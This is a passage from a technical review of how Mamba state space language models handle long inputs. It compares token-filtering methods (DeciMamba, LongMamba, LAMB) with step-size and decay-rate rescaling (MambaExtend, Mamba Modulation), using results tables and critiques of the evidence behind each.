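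The agreement makes it more likely that these layers carry information over long distances, but both studies used the same trained weights, so other Mamba models may not have such layers at the same depth. Layers 0 and 7, which were also critical in Yamamoto and colleagues' passkey test, come before the layers where deletion works, so a layer can evidently be essential for retrieval without being a good place to filter tokens.

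### Is delta a good measure of importance?

*Demystify Mamba in Vision* (2024) describes delta as an input gate that controls whether a token enters the state, and the retention factor as a forget gate. Delta is an imperfect measure of a token's importance because it also sets the retention factor. A large delta may mean that the token is worth remembering or that the older content is worth erasing. A filter based on average delta may therefore keep many tokens that mainly clear the state, such as those at sentence starts.

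The size of the write also depends on B and x, not only on delta. A score that combined all three would measure the write more directly, though it would still not show whether a later token needs that information.

Researchers who shorten inputs to save computation have faced the same choice of score. *Rethinking Token Reduction for State Space Models* (Zhan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) scores tokens in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Each token's score is what the layer reads from its state at that token, with negative values replaced by 0, averaged over channels. This score is different because the layer can read a lot of older content at a token that writes nothing new.

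The paper compares its score with other ways of summarizing the same output, but not with delta. In Mamba-1, replacing negative values with 0 raised average accuracy on six tasks from 40.7% to 57.6%. In Mamba-2, the difference was only 0.2 percentage points.

Zhan and colleagues also found that dropping tokens from ordinary text lowers accuracy. Using a deletion method designed for Transformers to cut the largest Mamba-1 model's computation by 20% lowered its average accuracy from 63.3% to 43.6%. Their own method, which merges some unimportant tokens into similar ones instead of deleting them all, still lowered it by 5.7 points. Deletion has to prevent a lot of forgetting to make up for such losses, and that is plausible only for texts much longer than the training length.

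#### A direct comparison on images

Vision Mamba models divide an image into small patches and process the patches as tokens. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Token Reduction for Vision Mamba*, scored patches by their average delta, as DeciMamba does for text, and merged the lowest-scoring patches into similar ones. They then tried other scores in the same procedure. The table gives the share of images that two models classified correctly after a 40% cut in computation:

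| Score for ranking patches | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| No reduction | 80.5% | 81.9% |
| Delta | 75.4% | 80.3% |
| B | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| C | 73.3% | 78.8% |
| Hidden features | 72.6% | 79.5% |
| Similarity to the token that represents the whole image | 68.8% | 77.8% |

Delta was also the best score when Ma and colleagues cut computation by 20% or 30%, but it never beat the next best by more than 0.9 percentage points. B came second in the smaller model, and they suggest that combining it with delta might work even better.

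Their complete method also beat two methods that use the layer's output as the score. In the smaller model, it reached 75.4%, compared with 71.5% and 71.2%. The methods differ in other ways, so delta may account for only part of this lead. It is also unclear whether the result carries over to long texts, because the images were not longer than those the models were trained on, and no question at the end determined which patches were important.

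#### Keeping the forgetting of deleted tokens

When DeciMamba drops a token, it removes both what the token would have written and what it would have erased. In *Exploring Token Pruning in Vision State Space Models*, Zhan, Kong and colleagues (2024) removed only the write, so a deleted patch still makes the state fade by one step. They also used the layer's output as the score and did not test delta.

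After further training, the smaller vision model reached 78.8% accuracy with this fading and 75.4% without it, using nearly the same amount of computation. Another model reached 81.7% with it and 79.3% without it. Fading helps the layer represent distance, because patches that were far apart contribute less to each other's outputs. If deleting patches also removes their fading, distant patches affect each other as if they were neighbors.

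This appears to contradict DeciMamba, which works by removing the forgetting. Input length probably explains the difference. In an image of the usual size, the step sizes add up to a total the model has learned to handle, and removing some of them disturbs that total. In a text eight times as long as those in training, the total is far too large, and removing most of it brings the layer closer to its training conditions. A version of DeciMamba that kept the forgetting of deleted tokens would test this. If its passkey retrieval failed at the same length as in ordinary Mamba, DeciMamba's benefit would come from less forgetting. If it still succeeded at 128,000 tokens, the benefit would come from removing the writes of unimportant tokens.

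## Filtering tokens only in the channels with long memory

DeciMamba deletes a token from every channel of a layer, including channels that would soon have forgotten it. *LongMamba*, which appeared at ICLR in April 2025, instead filters tokens only in channels that hold information for a long time, and does so separately for each one. Like DeciMamba, it works on a trained model without further training.

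### Local and global channels

LongMamba plots the table of weights for individual channels of the 130-million-parameter Mamba-1 model and marks how far back the weights stay above 0.001. On a text of 2,000 tokens, the length of the model's training sequences, three of five channels in layer 12 give weight only to nearby tokens, and the paper calls such channels local. The other two give weight to tokens throughout the text, and the paper calls these global. On a text of 16,000 tokens, the global channels no longer reach the beginning, because forgetting builds up over the text, which is the same problem DeciMamba counters. A random sample of 48 channels from the whole model shows the same pattern.

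A channel's reach on this measure depends on both the initial weight it gives a token and how slowly that weight decays. With A = -1 and steps of 0.01, a weight that starts at 1 falls to 0.001 after about 690 tokens, while one that starts at 0.01 falls to 0.001 after about 230.

*LongMamba* concludes that the global channels are mainly responsible for Mamba's ability to use long texts. The plots are consistent with this, but the researchers didn't test it by disabling the global channels and seeing what the model then did worse. Airlangga and colleagues' erasure experiment is better evidence, though only for recalling the first item of a list. A global channel also isn't necessarily selective. Jiang and Zhang found little overlap between the channels that keep the most by LongMamba's measure and those whose step size rises at the start of a text.

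### How the filter works

LongMamba has three steps:

1. It multiplies a channel's retention factors over a text of the training length and averages the result over the channel's state entries. If the average exceeds a fixed value, the channel counts as global.
2. For each global channel, it looks up a threshold that depends on the length of the input.
3. At any token whose delta is below the threshold, it sets the channel's retention factor to 1 and its write weight to 0, so the state passes through unchanged.

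The third step has the same effect as setting delta to 0 for that token in that channel. Unlike DeciMamba, LongMamba leaves the token in the sequence, so other channels can still record it, it can still pass through the paths that bypass the state, and later layers still receive it. Keeping the token means the method saves no time, and processing the prompt took up to 4.5% longer on average.

The researchers choose the threshold so that the total decay over the long input equals the total decay over a training text. Since A is fixed, the remaining step sizes only need to have the same sum as in training. This restores the usual retention for every entry of a channel, even if the entries decay at different rates.

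For example, suppose a state entry has A = -1, and every 2,000 tokens of text include 20 with a step size of 0.01, 380 with 0.002 and 1,600 with 0.0004:

| Text length | Tokens the channel processes | Number of tokens | Sum of step sizes | Share of the first token's write left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | All | 2,000 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 16,000 | All | 16,000 | 12.8 | 0.0003% |
| 16,000 | Steps of 0.002 or more | 3,200 | 7.68 | 0.05% |
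| 16,000 | Steps of 0.01 or more | 160 | 1.6 | 20% |

The threshold has to lie between 0.002 and 0.01. The channel then records only 160 tokens of the long text, although it recorded all 2,000 tokens of the short one. The filter has to skip far more than seven-eighths of the long text's tokens because the tokens with the smallest steps contribute least to the sum. A name with a step of 0.002 would therefore reach the state in a short text but not in a long one, even if it mattered equally in both.

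The match is only approximate. The researchers measured the distribution of step sizes in each channel on five random training texts and assumed it would be the same in longer texts. They calculated the thresholds in advance, at intervals of 1,000 tokens, so they don't respond to the step sizes in the actual input. Ben-Kish and colleagues found that the average step size in two important layers of the 130-million-parameter model grows in longer texts. In such layers the filter would skip too few tokens, and the total decay would stay above its training level.

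### Results

The main test was LongBench-E, a 13-task version of LongBench. The researchers used two ordinary Mamba models and Zamba2-1.2B, a hybrid that combines Mamba layers with Transformer attention. These are the average scores out of 100:

| Model | Unmodified | DeciMamba | LongMamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1.4B | 8.37 | 13.38 | 17.33 |
| Mamba2-1.3B | 8.21 | Not tested | 17.34 |
| Zamba2-1.2B | 11.43 | Not tested | 17.82 |

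Four tasks account for about 90% of the gain in Mamba-1.4B. Its score rose from 16.4 to 46.3 on one code-completion task, from 9.5 to 39.3 on another, from 17.3 to 40.6 on TriviaQA, and from 15.7 to 37.0 on TREC, which asks the model to classify questions after seeing examples. Scores on the other nine tasks rose by an average of 1.3 points.

This uneven pattern matters for the claim about memory because a model can often guess the next line of code from the lines just before it, as long as the long input hasn't disrupted its ordinary predictions. The score for matching a summary to its passage, the task that most directly requires searching a long text, rose only from 4.6 to 4.8. The score for counting distinct passages fell from 1.4 to 1.0, and the score on Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers, fell from 3.9 to 2.9. DeciMamba did better than LongMamba on four of the 13 tasks.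 In Zamba2, only passage counting got worse, from 5.7 to 3.3, and in Mamba2-1.3B every task improved.

The gain was smaller in Falcon Mamba 7B, which was a stronger model to begin with. Its average on the 21 LongBench tasks rose from 23.4 to 26.2. Its score on TREC stayed at 70.0, although the smaller model had improved greatly on that task.

#### Finding hidden numbers

RULER is a set of 13 synthetic tasks, most of which involve finding or tracking items in a long text. The filter raised Zamba2-1.2B's average score from 7.00 to 31.58 at 16,000 tokens, from 7.04 to 22.22 at 24,000, and from 2.72 to 13.83 at 32,000. These averages leave out two tasks on which the model scored zero with and without the filter. *LAMB* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a later method from several of the same researchers, includes all 13 tasks and gives averages of 5.92 without the filter and 26.72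 with it at 16,000 tokens.

The largest gain was in finding a number hidden in a collection of essays. At 16,000 tokens, Zamba2's accuracy on this task rose from 11% to 92%. Its accuracy stayed at 0.2% on tracking variables and rose only from 0% to 1% on one question-answering task. On naming the most frequent words, it fell from 13.7% to 0.7%. LAMB also skips most of the text but scored 30.7% on that task, so skipping text doesn't make such a low score unavoidable.

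The hybrid's success on the essays doesn't extend to the ordinary Mamba-2 model. With LongMamba, Mamba2-1.3B found every number hidden in repetitive filler but only 2% of those hidden in essays. Much of Zamba2's improvement may therefore depend on its attention layers, which can look up the number directly if the Mamba layers output usable vectors, though the two models also differ in other ways, including the length of their training sequences.

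The difference between filler and essays also fits how one would expect delta to behave. A number stands out among identical sentences, so its step size is probably among the largest. In an essay, many names and unusual words could have equally large steps.

#### Predicting the text of books

On books of up to 60,000 tokens, the perplexity of the unmodified models passed 40 soon after 10,000 tokens. DeciMamba lowered Mamba-1.4B's perplexity, but it still exceeded 30 by the end. LongMamba kept the perplexity of all three models below 20.

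*Mamba with Hierarchical Memory* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, without the filter, Mamba2-1.3B's perplexity rose from 14.8 at 4,000 tokens to 4,642 at 32,000. With LongMamba's filter, it rose from 10.3 to 12.8 over the same range. The filter prevents the large increase, but perplexity still rises slightly with more text, so these figures don't show that the model benefits from the additional context.

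### A retention of 10^-30

The value that separates global from local channels varies enormously between the models. The half-lives here are for a channel exactly at the limit that forgets at an even pace:

| Model | Minimum retention | Training length in tokens | Time to lose half the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1.4B | 10^-30 | 2,000 | 21 tokens |
| Zamba2-1.2B | 10^-5 | 4,000 | 240 tokens |
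| Mamba2-1.3B | 0.05 | 2,000 | 460 tokens |

For Mamba-1, the half-life is that of the channel's slowest entry, which almost entirely determines the average over entries when so little remains.

In Mamba-1.4B, a channel can therefore count as global even if only about 0.1% of what it stores remains after 200 tokens, a tenth of the training length. Such a channel would not look global in the plots. It would keep about a third of its content over a list of 32 tokens, far below the 70% that Airlangga and colleagues required.

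A limit this low probably also lets through a large share of the channels. With Gu and Dao's initial step sizes and decay rates, about three-quarters of Mamba-1's channels would pass. Training changes these values, and *LongMamba* doesn't report how many channels passed, but the filter may well act on most of Mamba-1.4B's channels.

LongMamba suggests that its method does better than DeciMamba because it treats local and global channels differently. If most channels count as global, other differences between the methods are at least as plausible as explanations. For instance, LongMamba selects tokens separately for each channel and passes every token on to the next layer.

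A channel at the limit also can't carry information across a long text after filtering. In a 16,000-token input, matching its total decay in training would lengthen its half-life about eightfold, to about 170 tokens. If filtering such channels helps, it probably does so by keeping them close to their training conditions. Alternatively, 10^-30 may have beaten stricter limits only very narrowly. The researchers don't report the other scores for this model.

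Mamba2-1.3B's average score fell unevenly from 17.34 to 14.87 as the limit dropped from 0.05 to 10^-5. Including channels with shorter memories therefore seems to hurt this model, which supports the distinction between local and global channels better than any of the Mamba-1.4B results do.

#### Tuning on the test

The researchers chose the limit for each model from 11 values by average score on LongBench-E, which also provides their main results. They chose among five settings for capping extreme step sizes during calibration in the same way. The reported averages are therefore probably somewhat too high.

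Tuning on LongBench-E can't explain most of the gain for Mamba2-1.3B, because even the worst limit in the results table gave 14.87, compared with 8.21 for the unmodified model. The choice of calibration texts also matters little, since ten different sets gave averages between 16.99 and 18.28. There is no such check for Mamba-1.4B, and its four-point lead over DeciMamba is small enough that tuning could account for part of it. RULER and the books are better tests because the researchers kept the settings they had chosen on LongBench-E.

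### Whether the skipped tokens were unimportant

*LongMamba* describes the filter as removing less important tokens. But as with DeciMamba, skipping any token also reduces forgetting, so the scores could rise even if some of the skipped tokens were important.

Reducing forgetting can help even without filtering out any tokens. Lu and colleagues report that rescaling the step sizes raised Mamba2-2.7B's average score on seven LongBench tasks from 8.75 to 13.60, and that rescaling the decay rates instead raised it to 14.98.

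An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests the opposite. They built a test version of Mamba-2 that reduces forgetting by adjusting delta based on the model's hidden states. Its perplexity, averaged over several text lengths, was 13.00, slightly better than LongMamba's 13.72. Yet it scored only 9.57 on LongBench, compared with 13.73 for LongMamba and 7.1 for the unmodified model. If both methods reduce forgetting enough to restore normal predictions, LongMamba's higher LongBench score might come from its choice of tokens. However, a smaller delta also weakens every write, so token selection is not the only difference between the two methods.

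Wang and colleagues instead argue that a state of fixed size can't distinguish all the possible histories of a long text, and prove that some histories must become nearly indistinguishable beyond a certain length. This may limit both methods, but it doesn't explain the difference between them, because their states are the same size.

#### Choosing tokens by their weight in later outputs

LAMB tests the choice of tokens more directly. It filters the same global channels but ranks tokens by how much weight they have in the outputs at the last 32 tokens of the prompt. These are the accuracies of Mamba2-1.3B on RULER at 16,000 tokens:

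| Task | Unmodified | LongMamba | LAMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number hidden in repetitive filler | 0% | 100% | 99% |
| Number hidden in essays | 0% | 2% | 90% |
| Most frequent words | 1% | 2% | 47% |
| Average of all 13 tasks | 0.3% | 10.8% | 34.0% |

The state can evidently hold a number from the essays long enough for the model to answer, but with LongMamba it usually doesn't, probably because the filter skips tokens the model needs.

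Ye and colleagues also measured how well delta identifies the tokens that matter later. In a 512-token prompt, about 20% of the tokens received 80% of the weight while the model generated its answer. When they kept a fifth of the tokens, choosing them by weight preserved about four times as much of this later weight as choosing them by delta.

Some of LAMB's advantage comes from ranking tokens using the last 32, which usually include the question. A filter based on delta can't take a later question into account, because a layer computes each token's delta before reading what follows. LAMB also averages each token's score with those of its neighbors, so it keeps whole stretches of text. Without this averaging, its score on RULER fell from 34.0% to 4.5%, below LongMamba's. A delta filter might also improve if it kept the neighbors of tokens with large steps, but LongMamba filters each token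 separately.

The two methods also differ in how much they forget. LAMB keeps a fixed number of tokens, 512 in this test, while LongMamba aims for a fixed total decay. The comparison shows that delta is a worse guide to which tokens to keep than a score that takes the question into account, but it doesn't show whether delta is better than choosing tokens at random.

#### Dropping random tokens with the same total decay

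A control could answer that question by skipping random tokens in each global channel until the remaining step sizes add up to the training total. In the example with 16,000 tokens, this means keeping a random one in eight:

| Tokens kept | Number kept | Tokens with the largest steps among them | Sum of step sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 0.01 or more | 160 | 160 | 1.6 |
| Random | 2,000 | About 20 | About 1.6 |

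Both versions forget equally fast and have the same total delta for writing, so they differ mainly in which tokens provide it. If the random version scored as well as LongMamba, the benefit would come from reduced forgetting, and delta would add nothing as a measure of importance. If LongMamba scored higher, tokens with large steps would more often be worth keeping than other tokens. The random version could even score higher on tasks that require many details, because it records over twelve times as many tokens.

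If each channel dropped different random tokens, nearly every token would still enter some channels, and the layer might recover it from those. A second version that drops the same tokens in all global channels would be a harsher test.

*LongMamba* doesn't include such a control. Its ablations vary only the limit for global channels and the calibration texts. *LAMB* and *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory*, which both compare their own methods with LongMamba, don't include one either. In the closest experiment on text, Ben-Kish and colleagues found that selecting tokens by delta worked better than selecting them at random, but they kept the same number of tokens in both cases instead of matching the total decay.

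Kubaty, Saladkou and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Train What You Run*, using Cobra-3B, a Mamba model that answers questions about images. They removed some of the image tokens before the first language layer. With computation cut to 10%, choosing which tokens to keep by that layer's delta gave an average score of 58.6, compared with 57.4 for a uniform selection that ignored their content. At 25%, the scores were 63.0 and 62.0, so delta's advantage was only about one point in both cases. A selector they trained for the purpose reached 61.1 at 10%, which shows that choosing by delta missed tokens that a better score could identify.

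## Rescaling step sizes or decay rates for longer texts

DeciMamba and LongMamba reduce forgetting by leaving tokens out. Two other methods keep every token and multiply a layer's rate of forgetting by a constant. MambaExtend scales the step sizes, delta, while Mamba Modulation scales the decay rates, A. Forgetting depends only on the product of delta and A, so the same factor has the same effect on a layer's forgetting in either method, although *Mamba Modulation* (Lu et al.) argues that delta is the wrong target. The methods differ in how strongly the state contributes to the layer's output.

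### Multiplying the step sizes

Azizi, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *MambaExtend*, attribute Mamba's poor performance on long texts to the growing sum of step sizes, as Ben-Kish and colleagues did. They first multiplied every step size in Mamba-1.4B by a single constant between 0 and 1. On texts of 32,000 tokens, the best constant lowered perplexity from about 268 to 23.5, still far above its perplexity of about 4 on texts of 2,000 tokens. They then gave each layer its own constant, because the sums differ greatly between layers.

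The calibration leaves the model's weights alone and finds the factors by trial and error:

1. It draws a random starting factor between 0 and 1 for each layer.
2. It moves every factor up or down by 0.1 at random and measures the loss on 20 sample texts. It then measures the loss again with all the moves reversed.
3. It shifts each factor slightly in the direction that gave the lower loss.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 fifty times.

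Azizi and colleagues calibrated separately for each text length, so a user has to know roughly how long the input will be. These are their perplexities on The Pile:

| Model | Step sizes | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | Original | 7.06 | 6.22 | 7.38 | 444 | 46,592 |
| Mamba-130M | Rescaled | 7.06 | 5.03 | 4.84 | 5.16 | 5.72 |
| Mamba-1.4B | Original | 4.34 | 4.19 | 14.4 | 260 | 6,304 |
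| Mamba-1.4B | Rescaled | 4.31 | 3.48 | 3.62 | 4.81 | 6.93 |
| Mamba2-780M | Original | 4.78 | 22.4 | 79 | 185 | 378 |
| Mamba2-780M | Rescaled | 4.59 | 3.89 | 4.25 | 5.56 | 5.00 |

A perplexity of 46,592 is about what a model would get by giving every token in its vocabulary of roughly 50,000 the same probability. Just 24 scaling factors, one per layer, reduced it to 5.72.

The calibration may not find the best factors. With the published settings, a difference of 1 nat between the two trials in a round shifts each factor by only 0.005. Fifty such rounds would move a factor by at most 0.25, so many factors may end up close to their random starting values. Azizi and colleagues report one result per model and length, so the variation between random starts is unknown.

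#### One factor per channel for passkeys

One factor per layer was not enough for passkey retrieval. Azizi and colleagues therefore gave each channel its own factor and trained the factors by ordinary gradient descent on passkey texts of about 4,000 tokens. They tested seven lengths from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, with the code at five different depths:

| What the researchers trained | Mamba-130M | Mamba-1.4B |
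|---|---|---|
| All weights | 71.4% | 82.8% |
| All weights, with DeciMamba's deletion | 85.7% | 74.2% |
| One factor per channel | 91.4% | 80.0% |

The scores match whole numbers of successes out of 35 tests, one for each combination of length and depth. The smaller model therefore succeeded on two more combinations with the factors than with DeciMamba, and the larger model succeeded on one fewer with the factors than with full training. After five epochs (passes through the training data) instead of one, the smaller model scored 94.3% with the factors and 93.1% with DeciMamba.

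With one factor per layer, Mamba-130M scored only 22.8%; using a separate factor for each channel raised the score considerably. A channel's factor multiplies its step sizes by the same amount at every token, so the ratio between the steps at a digit and at a filler word stays the same. The separate factors evidently helped by changing how long and how strongly each channel retains information, without making any single channel more selective about tokens.

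### Multiplying the decay rates

Lu and colleagues reused this calibration procedure and its settings but applied it to A. They attribute the problem to the size of the state. Entries that forget very slowly can accumulate large values in long texts, while entries that forget very quickly hold almost nothing. They argue that changing delta doesn't fix the underlying cause, which is the distribution of decay rates.

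For predicting text, they also used one factor per layer and 20 sample texts of the length to be tested. The table gives perplexities on PG-19, the collection of books:

| Model | What the factors multiply | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1.4B | Delta | 4.69 | 3.83 | 3.55 | 5.31 | 1,648 |
| Mamba-1.4B | A | 5.31 | 4.13 | 6.88 | 14.94 | 19.13 |
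| Mamba-2.8B | Delta | 4.25 | 3.63 | 5.25 | 87.00 | 60.00 |
| Mamba-2.8B | A | 4.44 | 5.63 | 8.94 | 12.75 | 40.00 |
| Mamba2-1.3B | Delta | 4.34 | 3.44 | 5.00 | 14.94 | 27.50 |
| Mamba2-1.3B | A | 4.38 | 3.44 | 3.28 | 4.03 | 4.72 |

Across 18 comparisons, including those at 4,000 tokens, scaling delta gave lower perplexity in 11, scaling A did in six, and one was a tie. Scaling A did better mainly on the longest texts and in Mamba-2. These results support a much weaker criticism of scaling delta than the claim that delta is the wrong target.

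The largest difference in the table may also come from a failed calibration. Lu and colleagues report a perplexity of 1,648 for Mamba-1.4B at 64,000 tokens with scaled step sizes, while Azizi and colleagues reported 16.12 for the same model, method, dataset and length. Random starting factors could produce such a difference, although the two groups' measurements on PG-19 also disagree at shorter lengths.

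Lu and colleagues' figures for the original models are hard to compare with those for the rescaled ones. At 2,000 tokens, the length of its training texts, Mamba-1.4B has a perplexity of 9.67 without rescaling and about 5 with either method. A few dozen scaling factors are unlikely to halve perplexity at a length the model was already optimized for, and in Azizi and colleagues' results calibration changed almost nothing at that length. Lu and colleagues may have used different texts or different ways of averaging for the original and rescaled models.

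For passkey retrieval, Lu and colleagues trained one scaling factor per channel in Mamba-1 and one per head in Mamba-2, using texts of 4,096 tokens. Scaling delta worked slightly better in the smaller Mamba-1 models, and scaling A worked better in the larger ones and in nearly all the Mamba-2 models. On LongBench, scaling A beat scaling delta by an average of 1.4 points in Mamba2-2.7B. Almost all of that difference came from two tasks that require combining information from several documents. Scaling A raised the score from 1.5 to 5.7 on one task and from 2.2 to 11.2 on the other, while the scores with scaling delta were 1.6 and 6.0.

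### Equal forgetting, different strength

The relation between the two methods follows from the weight that connects token j to a later token i. Let S be the sum of the step sizes after token j, up to and including token i, and let s be the calibrated factor:

    scaling delta:  C_i exp(s A S) s delta_j B_j
    scaling A:      C_i exp(s A S) delta_j B_j

The exponentials are identical, so both changes preserve the same fraction of every earlier write. The only difference is the s in front of delta_j, so scaling delta gives every pair of tokens s times the weight that scaling A gives. The same is true if the write weight uses the exact formula from the theorem instead of the simpler product in the released code.

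This equality holds within one layer that receives the same input in both cases. The layer's outputs still differ, so later layers compute different step sizes.

Lu and colleagues' argument that delta doesn't change the decay rates is therefore true of A itself but not of the retention factors, which the layer uses. Multiplying delta by a factor changes forgetting in the same way as multiplying A by that factor.

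The overall factor matters because neither method rescales the direct path around the state (the term with D). Suppose the state contributes 8 and the direct path contributes 2 after scaling A by 1/4. Scaling delta by 1/4 instead would reduce the state's contribution to 2 and leave the direct path's unchanged, so the state's share would fall from 80% to 50%.

In Mamba-1, the total also falls from 10 to 4, so the block adds less to the vector that entered it. Mamba-2 mostly removes this second effect because its normalization step rescales the sum of the state's output and the direct path, which would bring the totals of 10 and 4 to about the same size. The shares of 80% and 50% would remain. Without a direct path, normalization would almost completely cancel a single factor applied to the whole layer, so scaling delta and scaling A would be nearly the same intervention. With a separate factor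 for each head, as in Lu and colleagues' passkey test, the relative strengths of the heads would still differ.

Multiplying delta by s and dividing C by s would have exactly the same effect as multiplying A by s, as long as the direct path stays the same. A calibration could therefore learn one factor for forgetting and another for the strength of the state's output. If the learned forgetting factors were similar whether they multiplied delta or A, the disagreement over which of the two to scale would only be about output strength.

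#### How large the state becomes

A steady input shows how the choice affects the state itself. Suppose every token has a step size of 0.0005 and B times x equals 1 throughout. The table compares an entry that forgets at a moderate pace (A = -1) with one that hardly forgets (A = -0.001):

| Text and change | First write left, A = -1 | State, A = -1 | State, A = -0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens, no change | 37% | 0.63 | 1.00 |
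| 8,000 tokens, no change | 1.8% | 0.98 | 3.99 |
| 8,000 tokens, delta times 1/4 | 37% | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 8,000 tokens, A times 1/4 | 37% | 2.53 | 4.00 |

Scaling delta and scaling A both restore the first token's share to its value in the short text. Scaling delta also restores the size of both entries, because four times as many tokens each write a quarter as much. Scaling A doesn't reduce how much each token writes, so the first entry grows to four times its size in the short text, and the second grows almost exactly as much as it would with no scaling.

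If the input stays constant for long enough, the state settles at a fixed level. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, write each exact update as a weighted average of the old state and an equilibrium, B x/|A|, which doesn't depend on delta. In the released code, the equilibrium is larger by a factor between 1 and 1 + delta |A|, which is close to 1 for small steps. Halving A therefore roughly doubles the level, while halving delta barely changes it. For example, with B x = 1, A = -1 and a step size of 0.01, the state settles at 1.005. Halving A raises this to 2.005, and halving delta instead lowers it to 1.003.

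Real inputs vary, and positive and negative writes partly cancel. If successive inputs are independent and average zero, halving A makes a typical state about 41% larger, while halving delta makes it about 29% smaller. The state after halving A is again twice as large as the state after halving delta.

Scaling A by a factor below 1 makes the state larger than scaling delta by the same factor does. If exploding states are the problem, as Lu and colleagues argue, this is a reason to prefer scaling delta. For factors above 1, the same reasoning favors scaling A. With a steady input, tripling A cuts the level at which the state settles to a third, while tripling delta leaves it nearly unchanged, although both make the layer forget three times as fast.

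### The evidence for changing A

Lu and colleagues first compared the methods with the same constant factor, 2 or 3, in every layer. Scaling A gave lower perplexity than scaling delta, and in Mamba2-2.7B it kept perplexity from exploding on long texts. This comparison is cleaner than the calibrated one because equal factors make each layer forget the same amount under both methods for the same input. The advantage of scaling A should therefore come from the weaker output of the state.

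It is also surprising, because factors of 2 and 3 make the model forget faster. If Mamba's problem were only that distant tokens fade, faster forgetting should not help. A later comparison, which may have used the same constants, suggests that Mamba and Mamba2 respond differently. At 64,000 tokens, a constant factor on A lowered the perplexity of Mamba2-1.3B from 1,479 to 13.22, with little loss on short texts. In Mamba-1.4B, the constant raised perplexity at 2,000 tokens from 9.67 to 44.68.

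Lu and colleagues point out that some of MambaExtend's calibrated factors are above 1, which Azizi and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover. This is a fair objection to the idea that every layer needs smaller steps, but it doesn't show that delta is the wrong quantity to change. Multiplying delta by a factor above 1 makes a layer forget faster and write more strongly, which may help some layers in long texts.

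#### The theorem about state size

Lu and colleagues base their theoretical argument on a simplified model in which each state entry has a fixed retention factor, drawn at random from a range between 0 and 1, and the inputs and weights are random and independent. They derive the average squared size of the state after a very long text. This average grows without limit as the top of the range approaches 1, and they conclude that it vanishes as the top approaches 0.

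The second conclusion rests on a mistake in the proof. The proof should average 1/(1 - r^2), where r is the retention factor, but its final formula averages r/(1 - r^2) instead. When r is 0, an entry holds exactly what the latest token wrote, so its size should be the size of that write, but the formula gives zero. The first conclusion still holds after the correction.

The theorem also leaves out Mamba's selectivity, and its estimate for Mamba-2 treats the retention factor and delta as separate quantities, although the retention factor depends on delta. The theorem therefore can't establish that scaling A is better than scaling delta.

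#### State norms from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens

Lu and colleagues also measured the norm (overall size) of the states in Mamba2-1.3B. These are the largest and smallest values across layers:

| Tokens | Largest, ProofPile | Smallest, ProofPile | Largest, PG-19 | Smallest, PG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 131 | 0.0046 | 159 | 0.0033 |
| 2,000 | 175 | 0.0030 | 161 | 0.0014 |
| 4,000 | 893 | 0.0007 | 166 | 0.0050 |
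| 8,000 | 1,331 | 0.0007 | 876 | 0.0004 |
| 16,000 | 1,142 | 0.0004 | 1,241 | 0.0005 |
| 64,000 | 1,158 | 0.0005 | 1,243 | 0.0002 |

ProofPile is a collection of mathematical texts. On both datasets, the largest norm jumps about fivefold when the text doubles in length, and later levels off. With a fixed retention factor and steady input, doubling the length can at most double an entry's value, because the second half of the text adds no more than the first half did. So the step sizes, B or the values entering the layer must have changed too, unless the longer samples happened to contain very different text.

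The timing of the jump does fit the model's failure. On PG-19, the original model's perplexity rises from 25 at 8,000 tokens to 116 at 16,000, 634 at 32,000 and 1,479 at 64,000. If each figure averages the loss over the whole text, the implied loss per token is about 6.3 nats between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, 8.2 between 16,000 and 32,000, and 8.1 after that. The loss levels off at roughly the same length as the largest norm does. We can't tell from this agreement whether the large states cause the poor predictions or whether both result from something earlier in the network.

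#### A or its logarithm

The captions for the calibrated results say that the factors multiply log(A), while the text says that they multiply A. Mamba's code stores the logarithm of the decay rate's size, so either is possible, but they have different effects. Halving A slows every entry down. Halving the logarithm takes the square root of the decay rate's size, which moves all rates towards 1:

| Original decay rate | After halving A | After halving the logarithm |
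|---|---|---|
| -0.1 | -0.05 | -0.32 |
| -1 | -0.5 | -1 |
| -16 | -8 | -4 |

Lu and colleagues say they want to reduce the largest retention factors and raise the smallest. Halving log(A) does this within a single layer, whereas multiplying A by a single factor moves all of the layer's retention factors in the same direction. If the captions are right, the method has an effect in Mamba-1 that a per-layer factor on delta can't reproduce, which could explain part of its advantage on long texts. Comparing the scaling of delta, A and log(A) under the same calibration would show whether it does.

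### Models that forget too little

*Stuffed Mamba* makes the opposite diagnosis to MambaExtend's. It argues that Mamba-2 keeps too much old information in long texts, and that this interferes with what the model reads later. An earlier version of the paper called the resulting failure "state collapse".

In passkey retrieval, where a model must find a code hidden in a long text, Mamba-2 models with 370 million parameters or more almost always found the code in texts of up to 8,000 tokens, but often or always failed beyond 16,000. In the longest texts, they failed even when the code was very close to the end. Fading can't explain this, because a recent code has had little time to fade.

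Interference between stored values can explain errors on longer texts. To read a stored value, a layer multiplies the state by C, which should match the B it used when writing that value. This also retrieves other values written with similar Bs. A few such errors may do no harm, but their number grows with the length of the text unless the layer erases old content.

The researchers also measured how much of what the first token wrote to the state survives. Of the first eight heads in layer 38 of the 370-million-parameter model, three kept more than 99.7% of it after 8,000 tokens. By the survival formula, delta times the size of A averaged less than 0.0000004 per token in those three heads.

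*Stuffed Mamba* gives the training length of these models as 8,000 tokens, while Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, give 2,048 for the official Mamba-2 models. The shorter figure is more likely to be right because Gu helped design Mamba-2. If it is, the heads retained nearly everything across about four times their training length.

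#### Making the model forget

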